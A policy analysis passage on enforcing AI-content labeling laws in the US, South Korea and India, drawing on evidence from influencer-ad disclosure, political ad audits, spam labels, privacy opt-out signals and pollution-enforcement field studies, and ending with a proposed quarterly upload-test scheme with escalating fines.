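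Courts may be a greater threat to state labeling laws. According to Mills, federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii by September for violating the constitutional protection of free speech. Those rulings concern political deepfakes and don't settle whether a state can make a company add a hidden mark to its product's output. A provider sued under California's Act could still argue that the state was forcing it to speak. That objection seems stronger against a visible label than against metadata, because a visible label puts words in front of the viewer.

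### A federal bill with uneven enforcement

The US Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Brian Schatz, would set national rules. Providers would have to make their output detectable and add a visible label and a machine-readable mark that records the system, its version and the time of creation. Platforms would have to show clearly that marked content is AI-made and keep the mark when a file moves to another platform. Such moves are one of the main ways marks disappear today. Like California's Act, the bill doesn't require platforms to look for AI content that arrives without a mark.

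The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce these duties. It could also approve technical standards, and a company that followed them would count as complying. Signatories of the EU's Code get less protection, because authorities can still investigate them.

The bill would let many more people sue over tampering. The US attorney general, state officials, and providers or platforms harmed by the tampering could sue anyone for falsifying marks or selling tools to remove them. Damages could reach $2,500 for each tool or service, so a person who stripped the marks from 1,000 videos for customers could owe up to $2.5 million. A court could triple the amount for a repeat offense within three years. Researchers who remove marks in good faith to test them would be exempt.

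Under this division, anyone harmed on their own service could pursue a small seller of removal software, but only the FTC could act against a large provider that never added a mark. If the FTC shared the administration's dislike of AI regulation, it could leave that part of the law unused. Schatz has also co-sponsored a separate AI safety bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills, so the smaller sums for tampering don't reflect a general reluctance to punish AI companies. Both bills are only proposals.

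### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt to the rules. Among the delays outside China, this is the clearest case of a government choosing not to enforce its rules, because the duties already apply.

The government's motive for the pause is harder to judge. The Ministry of Science and ICT both enforces the Act and promotes the country's AI industry, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But the government announced the pause publicly and applied it to every company, and new regulators commonly begin with advice and corrections. A government that wanted to favor particular companies could have done so more quietly by choosing which cases to pursue.

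The pause makes little difference to large companies, because the maximum fine is too small to deter them, but the fine could deter a small developer. The first real evidence of whether the government will enforce the rules will come after January 2027, when it has to start imposing fines, extend the pause, or let the pause become permanent without announcing it.

### What India dropped from its draft

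India softened its rules instead of giving companies more time. A draft published in October 2025 would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of an image or video, and an audible one to run for the first 10% of a recording. Technology companies objected, and the final rules of February 2026 require only a prominent label. They took effect ten days after they were published. The government also gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order.

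Dropping the size requirement addressed a reasonable complaint, since a label covering a tenth of every picture would spoil many harmless ones. But it also made violations harder to prove, because people can disagree about whether a label is prominent, whereas an inspector can measure whether it covers 10% of an image. China's first labeling rule had the same weakness, and its regulators later set a minimum text size. India could have chosen a smaller figure instead of none. The change looks like a single concession to industry in rules that otherwise became stricter, so it doesn't fit a general policy of sparing platforms.

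There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply in India. The upload tests on Instagram, YouTube and other platforms didn't examine whether platforms check users' declarations, as India requires. The main penalty, the loss of legal immunity, also has no effect until someone takes a platform to court over a particular post. The first visible enforcement may therefore come from a lawsuit by a person harmed by a deepfake, whose lawyers would have to convince a judge that the platform never properly checked the uploader's declaration.

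## How earlier online disclosure rules fared

AI labeling rules are too new to have much of a record, but governments and platforms have spent more than twenty years asking people online to disclose things they would rather hide. Influencers have to say when a brand has paid them, and political advertisers have to say who is paying for an ad. Some American states once required email marketers to label advertisements. California makes websites act on a signal from visitors who don't want companies to sell their data. That signal is less like a label but very much like a metadata mark.

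### Paid posts by influencers

European and American rules require influencers to disclose paid posts, for example with the hashtag "#ad". Officials checked 576 influencers in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland for the European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024). They found that 97% had posted commercial content, but only 20% consistently disclosed it. According to CDE Almería's *Only 1 in 5 influencers consistently disclose their advertising content*, 38% didn't use the platforms' own disclosure tools, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" tag. De La Feld (2024) reported that national authorities planned to contact 358 of the influencers. This was a single check, so it can't show whether the follow-up worked.

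The American figures are worse. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) studied more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. About 773,000 carried a disclosure. To find hidden ads among the rest, the researchers trained software on the wording of disclosed ads and ordinary posts. The software classified 24% of these posts as ads, but in tests it had wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary posts and missed 11% of ads. Correcting for both errors lowered the share to about 20%, or roughly 19 million hidden ads, which made up 96% of all paid posts.

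This estimate assumes that hidden ads read like disclosed ones, which nobody can check without seeing the payments. But when the researchers deliberately biased the method toward finding fewer hidden ads, the estimated share was still 82%.

The FTC had tightened its rules during those years. It issued guidance for social media in 2015, sent letters to 90 influencers and marketers in 2017, and gave clearer instructions in 2019. But it had never fined an influencer. The only brand it had fined, the tea and skincare company Teami, paid $1 million, about the price of four celebrity posts. The FTC relied mainly on consumer complaints to find violations, and platforms didn't search systematically for hidden ads and weren't liable for them. The average brand left 98.4% of its paid posts undisclosed in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021.

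In December 2019 the FTC said that disclosures had to come at the start of a post. Only nine of the 268 brands clearly made this change, and the same nine also began disclosing a much larger share of their paid posts. They were mostly older companies, such as Best Buy and Disney. Brands usually dictate what a paid post must include, so they can write a disclosure requirement into their influencers' contracts.

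Stricter rules may help too. Ershov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ershov and Mitchell, which found that 40 to 60% of paid posts by Instagram influencers in Germany, where the rules were stringent, lacked a disclosure. The fairest comparison is with the 82% on Twitter, because both figures come from the method that finds fewer hidden ads. Some of the gap could still come from differences between the platforms and the influencers studied.

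The Netherlands began requiring influencers to register with its media regulator, which gives officials a list of people to inspect. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Across Platforms and Languages*, examined 150 registered influencers and found that they still disclosed too little. Those with more followers weren't necessarily more compliant. A list evidently isn't enough to secure disclosure if influencers don't expect officials to use it.

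An influencer hiding a payment is in much the same position as a creator hiding the use of AI. Both fear losing viewers, though *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) found that disclosed ads didn't necessarily get much less engagement than hidden ones. Viewers also have trouble recognizing undisclosed ads. When Ershov and colleagues showed people known ads without the disclosure hashtags, 34% of respondents didn't identify them as ads.

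A payment leaves no trace in an influencer's post, so disclosure depends entirely on the influencer. But an AI generator can mark every file automatically at creation. The influencer figures are therefore a poor guide to AI files that still have their marks. They are more relevant once someone has stripped the marks, because disclosure then depends on the creator again.

### Political ads on Facebook

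Facebook's company policy required political advertisers to verify their identity, declare each political ad and name whoever paid for it. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) collected 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021.

Self-declaration worked far better among political advertisers on Facebook than among influencers. Candidates, parties and other obvious political actors had to declare every ad, and they declared about 95% of their 2.6 million ads. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the study covered only pages with at least one ad that Facebook already knew to be political. It would have missed any political advertiser that never declared an ad and never got caught.

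Political advertisers had good reasons to comply. A party is easy to identify and will want to advertise again, and Facebook can refuse ads because it reviews them before they run. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the United States before the 2020 election because the advertisers hadn't completed its authorization process, though that count may include repeated attempts to run the same ad.

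Facebook did much worse with undeclared ads that got past this first review. Of about 123,000 such ads from obvious political actors, it caught 4.9% within two weeks. In the United States, less than 1% of political actors' ads ran undeclared and undetected, compared with as much as 45% in Malaysia, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*.

The researchers examined 300 American ads that Facebook had flagged as political and judged that 55% fell outside the policy, including many for ordinary products. They couldn't agree on another 23%. Counting both missed and wrongly flagged ads, they estimate that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads in question.

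Some of the missed ads required no difficult judgment to identify. In Brazil, Facebook missed more than 7,600 ads from candidates and parties that it could have caught by matching advertisers' registration numbers with an official list.

Getting caught also had little effect on the worst offenders. The 75 pages with the most flagged ads all kept advertising. Only 22 of them began declaring more of their ads, and 12 of those soon slipped back. After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States. During the ban, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran about 71,000 undeclared ones. Many of these advertisers were apparently willing to declare their ads when that only added a notice, but stopped once it meant the ads couldn't run.

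Compliance may have improved before the audit. An earlier study found that 9.7% of known political ads in 2018 and 2019 had run undeclared and been caught by Facebook, compared with 1.7% in the audit. Le Pochat and colleagues think advertisers may have become more aware of the rule, but worse detection by Facebook would also lower the percentage.

Facebook's system resembles the way platforms handle AI content, in that uploaders declare what they post and software catches some of those who don't. Facebook had to judge from an ad's content and context whether it was political, while a platform can often read a mark that shows AI made a file. But platforms know less about most people who upload ordinary posts than Facebook knew about authorized political advertisers. Even in advertising, fraudsters get through. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of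 political ads peddling false information* (2024) describes more than 8,000 misleading ads, most of them promoting an investment scam, and says they included AI-manipulated videos of politicians.

### Labels on commercial and sexual email

By the start of 2004, about 20 American states had passed laws requiring labels in the subject line of some commercial email, usually "ADV:" for advertisements or a similar code for sexual material. *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005), an FTC report, found that only 2% of the messages the agency reviewed for an April 2003 study carried an "ADV" label. Only five of the state laws were in force then, so many of the unlabeled messages may have been legal.

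Few states managed to enforce their laws. California won one case that included labeling violations, and the court imposed a $2 million penalty. Missouri filed two cases but couldn't deliver the legal papers to the defendants. The states had little time to do more, because most had passed their laws in 2003 and a federal law overrode them on 1 January 2004.

South Korea kept its labeling requirement and made it more precise. Spammers had evaded filters by writing the label as "A\*D\*V\*", so legislators banned such alterations in 2002. Spam kept increasing, and later that year legislators also required an "@" symbol in the subject line. The FTC knew of no study of whether adding the symbol helped.

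The FTC advised Congress against a national label for marketing email. It argued that investigators could already recognize illegal spam easily but struggled to find the sender, and a label wouldn't help with that. Filters would discard labeled messages from honest marketers, while unlabeled fraud would still reach the inbox. The FTC preferred email authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain listed as its sender.

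One commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, dissented. He agreed that labels would do little against fraud but thought they would help people sort legitimate companies' advertising. He pointed out that legitimate marketers, not spammers, had fought the proposal in Congress because they feared people wouldn't read labeled email. The two sides disagreed mostly about what the label was for, since a rule that fraudsters ignore can still inform people about everyone else's messages. Viewers may likewise learn a lot about ordinary advertisements from AI labels, even if they learn very little about deliberate fakes.

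Federal law required a "SEXUALLY EXPLICIT" warning on sexual email. *Canning Spam* (Fallows, 2005) reports that the FTC filed its first complaint under that rule on 3 January 2005, a year after the law took effect. A slow first year therefore has precedent among labeling rules, though one complaint is little evidence of how many senders complied.

Spammers are comparable to people who strip marks or run an open-weight model on their own computer, since both can be almost impossible to find, but the comparison doesn't fit large AI providers, which are known companies with products to sell. Email authentication has a closer counterpart in C2PA, because both rely on technical evidence of origin rather than on senders describing their messages honestly.

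### Opt-out signals in California

Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that, once switched on, automatically sends each website a signal not to sell or share the user's data. The website has to honor the signal and pass it to the advertising companies whose software it uses, much as a platform has to read a metadata mark and pass it on.

Every major browser adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, but no law required websites to honor it, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, explains. California enforces the newer signal. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in a case over ignoring it. Disney later paid $2.75 million, according to the audit firm webXray, quoted in Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that Colorado and Connecticut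 have also brought cases.

The measurements below come from *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026). The first paper cites the 2022 figure from earlier research.

| Date | Sites counted | Share that recorded the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sites with a "do not sell" link | 12% |
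| December 2023 | 3,226 sites that appeared to sell or share data and kept a readable consent record | 44% |
| February 2024 | 3,402 sites, chosen the same way | 43% |
| April 2024 | 3,566 sites, chosen the same way | 45% |
| August 2025 | 1,310 sites using an older industry format for consent records | 47% |

Compliance seems to have risen sharply after the first settlement and then stalled at just under half, but the rise is hard to attribute to enforcement. The later studies counted only sites that kept a standard consent record, and Hausladen and colleagues found such records on only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data. A change to the law in January 2023 also gave sites another reason to comply, because those that honored the signal no longer needed a "do not sell" link. The same change removed smaller sites from the law's scope, which cut the number of companies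 covered by about 24%, according to *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023).

The settlement didn't bring quick compliance. Three months later, in November 2022, the same study found that only 212 of 2,429 sites with the required link (9%) honored the signal. The three most comparable measurements, from December 2023 to April 2024, barely differed.

Recording an opt-out does not by itself stop tracking. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertising companies in their data never received a consent record in the standard formats. After an opt-out, only 5 to 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels, invisible images that notify another company of a visit to the site. Some of that tracking may be legal, because the law lets sites share data with contractors that use it only on the site's behalf.

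A separate audit by webXray covered more than 7,000 sites. Google's tracking continued in 86% of cases despite the signal, Meta's in 69% and Microsoft's in 50%, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. WebXray benefits from finding violations because it sells its tool to lawyers who look for them.

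These results suggest that automatic marks may not solve the labeling problem. The opt-out signal is a yes or no in a published format, far easier to read than C2PA metadata, yet many sites fail to act on it or pass it on. Platforms may have less reason to resist labeling, since websites may lose advertising income each time they honor an opt-out, while a platform may lose almost nothing when a viewer skips a labeled video. Failures to label are also easier to prove, because an upload test shows whether a label appeared, while outsiders can't see the private contracts that make some tracking legal.

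### When people declare and when intermediaries check

Self-declaration worked best for people who were easy to identify, needed continued access to the service and lost little by being honest. Political advertisers fit that description until Facebook's ban gave them more to lose by being honest, while spammers never fit it. Creators who post AI content in bulk on TikTok fall in between, having disclosed it in somewhat under half their posts.

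Besides reminding forgetful creators, a compulsory question at upload like China's could therefore deter professionals who depend on their audience, provided the platform suspends people for lying. It would probably do no more against someone spreading a fake from a disposable account than the "ADV:" label did against spam.

There is less evidence on making the intermediary responsible. American platforms faced no liability for hidden influencer ads and didn't look for them. Many email providers chose not to filter by the "ADV" label. Facebook set its own rule, and no regulator fined it under that rule for the ads it missed. Only California's websites faced legal penalties for failing to act on someone else's signal, and about half of those measured complied. None of these cases shows what a large platform would do if each missed label carried a serious fine.

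Facebook's record suggests that an intermediary has the most control before publication, when it can still refuse the content. It also shows why outsiders need to check the intermediary's work. Le Pochat and colleagues could count the ads Facebook missed only because Facebook published all active ads in a searchable library. They had to collect the ads daily because those not marked as political disappeared from the library when they stopped running.

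Hausladen and colleagues advise regulators to start with the biggest web publishers. These publishers tend to use the same consent software on all their sites, so correcting one company's software can fix many sites at once, without regulators having to check every intermediary.

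## Field studies of inspections, fines and publicity

Some studies of pollution and workplace safety can show how much difference enforcement made, which the record of earlier disclosure rules can't because laws and technology often changed at the same time. In these studies, researchers either varied enforcement at random or found a calendar or cutoff that varied it almost at random. Factories differ from AI companies, though, so each result applies to labeling only under certain conditions.

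### Auditors that factories couldn't choose

A regulator with few inspectors can require firms to pay for outside audits, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to report favorable results. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions.

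The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half of them carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

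Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than it cost to take the measurements properly. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

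The factories under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at high risk of punishment but changed little for factories just over the limit.

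The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimated effect on pollution, which falls from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

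Later research from China supports that warning. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines a reform that assigned outside firms to run cities' air pollution monitoring stations. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' characteristics, much as in a random draw. But a city could still give its assigned firm other business, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed such contracts. Assigning monitors centrally is therefore not enough if those being monitored can reward them in other ways.

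Independent audits of AI labels can work only if a second auditor can repeat the first one's measurements and the regulator acts on bad results. Auditors can repeat measurements of metadata marks and platform labels. Rechecking a fifth of a 385-file upload test, for example, would take about six hours at five minutes a file. For a secret text watermark, both auditors would need access to the provider's key or detector. Whether regulators will act on bad results is still unknown in most places. The EU already has the problem of companies paying their own auditors, because Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms pay for their yearly audits.

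### Twice as many inspections, little more compliance

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment the same team ran with the same regulator at the same time. The team doubled the inspection rate at a group of factories and required the extra visits to go to factories chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers' explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When Gujarat's inspectors chose where to go, they visited half the factories less than once a year, but could visit those they expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, and only extreme violators faced much risk of a severe penalty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the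 regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, so better measurements would have made its choices even more effective.

An experiment directly showed that the extra inspections had a weak effect. The threefold advantage of targeting is less certain because it comes from simulations based on a model of how factories and inspectors behave.

To target the worst offenders, regulators need an easy way to identify them in advance. For labeling, they have one for providers and platforms. An inspector who tested a few files in September would have found that Luma's output carried no machine-readable mark, and Indicator's census named seven companies without a public detector. Regulators have no comparable list of creators who strip marks.

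Discretion also makes it easier for regulators to overlook violations. Gujarat's inspectors used theirs to pursue the worst polluters, but an agency that both polices and promotes AI might use it to be lenient with companies.

### What other firms learn from a fine

A fine can affect firms the regulator never visits, if it convinces them they could be next. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tests for this effect among American pulp and paper mills subject to water pollution limits. In the year after a mill was fined, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. Shimshack and Ward report that the other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one fined. They detected no effect on compliance from non-monetary sanctions.

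The two-thirds drop is large in relative terms, but violations were already rare. In an average month, about 98% of plants met the limits for two common pollutants, so a two-thirds drop would cut the share breaking them from about 2% to 0.7%. A single fine may do much less in an industry where most firms are breaking the rule.

Regulators also don't impose fines at random. A state that begins fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways, and statistical adjustments can only partly separate the effect of fines from the effect of those other changes. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) examined how 116 American pulp and paper mills complied with air pollution rules. It also found that enforcement increased compliance, but the effect varied among plants, and mills that made pulp responded less to inspections.

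American mills have to report their own discharges, so they could rarely count on a violation going unnoticed. When one was fined, the others learned that the regulator would punish violations it already knew about. A labeling fine would deter other firms in the same way only if their violations were just as visible. Missing detectors and unmarked output are that visible, so a first California case against one of the seven companies could plausibly prompt the other six to comply. Individual creators' violations are less visible, and most creators have good reason to think nobody will notice them.

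Violations can continue after a well-publicized penalty even when they are easy to see. Most websites still ignored opt-out signals after the Sephora settlement. Their owners may not have heard about the case, or may have doubted that California would pursue thousands of smaller sites. The paper mills belonged to a single industry with far fewer firms, and AI providers are closer to them in that respect.

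### Naming violators in the local news

Publicity can give more firms the same warning at little cost. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers fined at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020).

The cutoff created something close to an experiment, since an employer fined $41,000 had probably done nothing much worse than one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this to estimate the effect of publicity on other workplaces, which violated fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Talking Biz News (2020) reports a 73% improvement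 at other facilities.

OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, a problem Johnson examines in an appendix. If a press release changed which workplaces inspectors visited, those they visited afterwards might have been safer to begin with. Injuries also fell, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

The result also doesn't show that publicity would work for an agency that never imposes fines. Every press release announced a penalty of at least $40,000, and Johnson notes that some employers may not have known they could be fined. Workplaces on both sides of the cutoff had neighbors that OSHA had punished, so the study measures only what publicity adds to a penalty.

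Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly worried that their workers might quit, organize or demand higher pay after reading about the dangers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

Shaming would therefore improve AI labeling if companies feared the reaction of people who cared about missing labels. This is only partly the case. A missing watermark doesn't endanger a company's staff, and viewers tend to engage less with labeled posts, so they may not punish a platform for leaving labels off. Business customers and advertisers could care more. A company that has publicly promised to mark its output also has more to lose than an obscure app.

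Journalists have already tried something similar without a regulator. Indicator publicly ranked Instagram last in March 2026, and Instagram did far better in the September test. The ranking may have contributed, but the two tests aren't directly comparable, and new laws were taking effect in the same period.

### Small fines and rising ones

Most of these studies assume that a penalty improves compliance. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found an exception in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who picked up their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centers roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed high even after the centers dropped the fine.

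Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about making a teacher wait. Once there was a fee, lateness looked like a service they could buy. Or parents may have feared something worse, such as losing their place, and learned from the fine how little would happen. The study involved only ten centers in one city, and a parent who sees the teacher every day feels a kind of pressure that a company dealing with a regulator may not.

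A small fine for not labeling could backfire in this way if people currently label out of a sense of duty and the fine is less than the cost of labeling. Some hobbyists probably do label out of duty, but the EU and California don't fine hobbyists who leave labels off. A fine is less likely to backfire with large companies, though most big developers marked their images before EU law required it. A few of them could come to treat South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 as a fee for not labeling.

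Regulators can keep first fines small and still threaten severe penalties by punishing repeat violations more heavily. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes higher fines on repeat violators of air pollution rules and can designate them "high priority violators", which exposes them to closer scrutiny. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if the EPA treated every violation alike. If it collected the same amount in fines, the damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To hold the damage constant, it would have to raise fines by 519%, to about six times their current level.

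An invented example shows how escalation saves so much. Suppose 20 factories each develop a fault that causes one violation and will cause another unless they make a €100,000 repair. If the regulator fines every violation €110,000, they all make the repair, but they also pay a total of €2.2 million for the violations that have already happened. If the regulator waives the fine for the first violation, they still make the repair and pay no fines. A regulator that meets resistance whenever it imposes a large fine gets the same repairs with far less conflict.

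The EPA figures come from a model fitted to data on real plants, because the agency never tried enforcement without escalation. Blundell and colleagues assume that plants consider future penalties when deciding when to invest. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, students facing a similar scheme responded less sharply than theory predicted. If plant managers are also less calculating than Blundell and colleagues assume, the true benefit of escalation could be smaller than the model's estimate.

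Escalation works only against offenders the regulator can recognize again. These include large providers and platforms, but not creators with disposable accounts or small apps, which can return under another name. China's regulator promises stricter treatment for platforms that keep refusing to fix problems, while California's $5,000 penalty stays the same for repeat offenders.

### Good behavior on inspection days

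Any of these penalties deters less if firms know when the regulator will be checking. Many American air monitoring stations used to measure particle pollution only every sixth day, on a schedule that the EPA published before the year began. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution around 1,193 of these stations on the other five days.

The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. Stations that measured every day showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared where a station closed. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, so the cheating was concentrated where a bad reading would have the most serious consequences.

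Local governments, as well as factories, may have adjusted their behavior. Counties that fail the standard face stricter rules for their industries and can lose federal highway money. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. The satellite passed over once a day, in mid-morning, and couldn't show who had cut their emissions, so the evidence that someone responded to the monitoring schedule is much stronger than the evidence about who did.

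Some local governments apparently went further and turned the monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors tended to stop recording when the government had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. They developed the test on a monitor in Jersey City, then applied it to more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. A labeling regulator that relied on a provider's own detector or logs would need to check for similar outages at times when violations were likely.

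Firms can game a schedule if they can predict it and can change their behavior cheaply for a short time. Zou found large gaps more often in counties with many wood product plants, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production to another day. A coal power station that runs around the clock can't do this as easily. A platform can do it more easily than either, because stricter labeling may need only a change of settings. Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion with software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

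Platforms could therefore game inspections of AI labeling, particularly under Chinese campaigns, which announce a period of intense inspection. They could also game upload tests that always use new, empty accounts by learning to recognize those accounts.

Checking more often appears to help. Around stations that measured every third day, the pollution gap was below 0.3% and could have been chance, though Zou found signs that even this schedule could be gamed in some places. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, which is why the EPA allowed stations to skip days. Frequent checks are more affordable for labels. Running a 385-file upload test every month would take about 385 hours a year, roughly a fifth of one full-time job.

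Zou also discusses randomizing the dates of inspections. This is compatible with the finding from Gujarat that random inspections achieved little, because that experiment randomized which factories the inspectors visited. A regulator can use evidence to decide which companies to test and still test them on dates they can't predict.

### Do more inspections help without credible penalties?

The two Gujarat experiments both gave the same regulator more information about the same kind of factory. Better audits reduced pollution, but doubling the number of inspections barely improved compliance. The regulator's penalties largely explain the difference. Factories cleaned up when the new information put them at risk of closure, and mostly carried on as before when it showed only a moderate violation that the regulator would probably leave unpunished. Pande and Ryan (2023) describe India's environmental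 penalties as large but infrequent, and as an inefficient way of getting firms to reduce pollution.

Zou's results suggest that more frequent monitoring can work without any change in penalties, but the counties in the study already had a lot to lose from a bad reading. The research on paper mills also suggests that consequences matter, since fines improved compliance and nonmonetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

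The effect of the OSHA press releases that Johnson studied is harder to reconcile with the paper mill result, which suggests that nonmonetary sanctions do little. OSHA inspected workplaces and fined violators both before and after 2009, yet publicity had a far larger effect than another inspection would have. The most likely explanation is that nonmonetary sanctions differ greatly in how much they harm the firm. An official letter that nobody else reads does it almost no harm, while a newspaper story can drive away workers. By the same logic, China's removal of an app from the stores may deter developers more than a moderate fine would, and a private correction order may hardly deter them at all.

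None of these studies tested what inspections achieve when firms are sure they won't face any penalty. South Korea's year without fines comes close to those conditions, but nobody appears to have published repeated upload tests from there. The Gujarat result suggests that more testing alone may achieve little. California could run an upload test on every large platform each month after 1 January 2027, but a platform that failed would have little reason to improve until the attorney general or a city attorney sued another platform.

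## Enforcement designs compared with the evidence

A labeling check changes little if a company faces no consequences for failing it. The designs below differ in who does the check, who pays for it and how easily officials can ignore the result.

### Routine tests with published scores

In the simplest design, a regulator runs unannounced upload tests and publishes each platform's score. The equipment is cheap; Rijsbosch and colleagues used four free tools to read the marks in their September test files.

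Platforms' own reports are a poor way to check whether they label AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not filter for labels in the EU's public database of platforms' moderation decisions. The only entries they could break down were Instagram's on synthetic media, and 99.97% of those recorded a removal or demotion.

Publishing a platform's score may not put pressure on it if its users and advertisers don't care about labels, and platforms could learn to recognize the test accounts. Attaching fixed consequences to the test results would make the first problem easier to manage, and varying the uploads would help with the second.

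### A quarterly test of five platforms

Suppose a law requires large platforms to label at least 90% of the AI-made files that arrive with a standard mark. Every quarter, the regulator uploads 400 marked AI-made files and 100 human-made ones to each of five platforms, on dates the platforms can't predict. The AI-made files come from many generators, and volunteers upload some of the test files from their own long-standing accounts. After 24 hours, the regulator records which files each platform has labeled.

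Each round of testing takes about 208 hours at five minutes a file. Four rounds a year take 833 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Lawyers and appeals would probably cost more than the testing.

A platform fails if it labels fewer than 340 of the 400 marked files (85%) or more than five of the 100 human-made ones. Without the second condition, a platform could pass by labeling everything. The gap between 85% and the legal standard of 90% protects platforms from bad luck:

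- A platform that really labels 90% of marked files would fail less than once in 1,000 tests.
- One that labels 85% would fail about half the time.
- One that labels 80% would fail about 99% of the time.
- One that labels 65%, the combined rate for marked files in September, would practically always fail.

These figures assume that each file fails independently of the others. In practice, a platform that can't read one format will miss every file in that format, so the regulator should use the same mix of formats for every platform.

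After a first failure, the regulator publishes the score, sends the platform the files it missed and allows 30 days for repairs. It then retests with 500 new files on an unannounced day in the following month. A platform that fails again owes a €1 million fine. For the next two years, each failed quarterly test brings a fine double the last, with no new notice period. A new notice period after each failure would let a platform repair its software for every retest and switch it off afterwards.

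A platform that changed nothing would owe €1 million, €2 million, €4 million and €8 million over four quarters, or €15 million in total. Suppose it saves €2 million a year by leaving labels off. The table compares its position under three arrangements, each with the same potential penalty of €15 million. The percentages for being caught and fined are invented, except that the test would almost certainly catch this platform.

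| Arrangement | Chance that officials find and prove the failure | Chance that they then impose the fine | Chance of punishment | Expected fines in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regular testing | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | €75,000 |
| Quarterly tests, officials as lenient as before | Nearly 100% | 5% | 5% | €750,000 |
| Quarterly tests, fines due unless officials publish a reason to waive them | Nearly 100% | 80% | 80% | €12 million |

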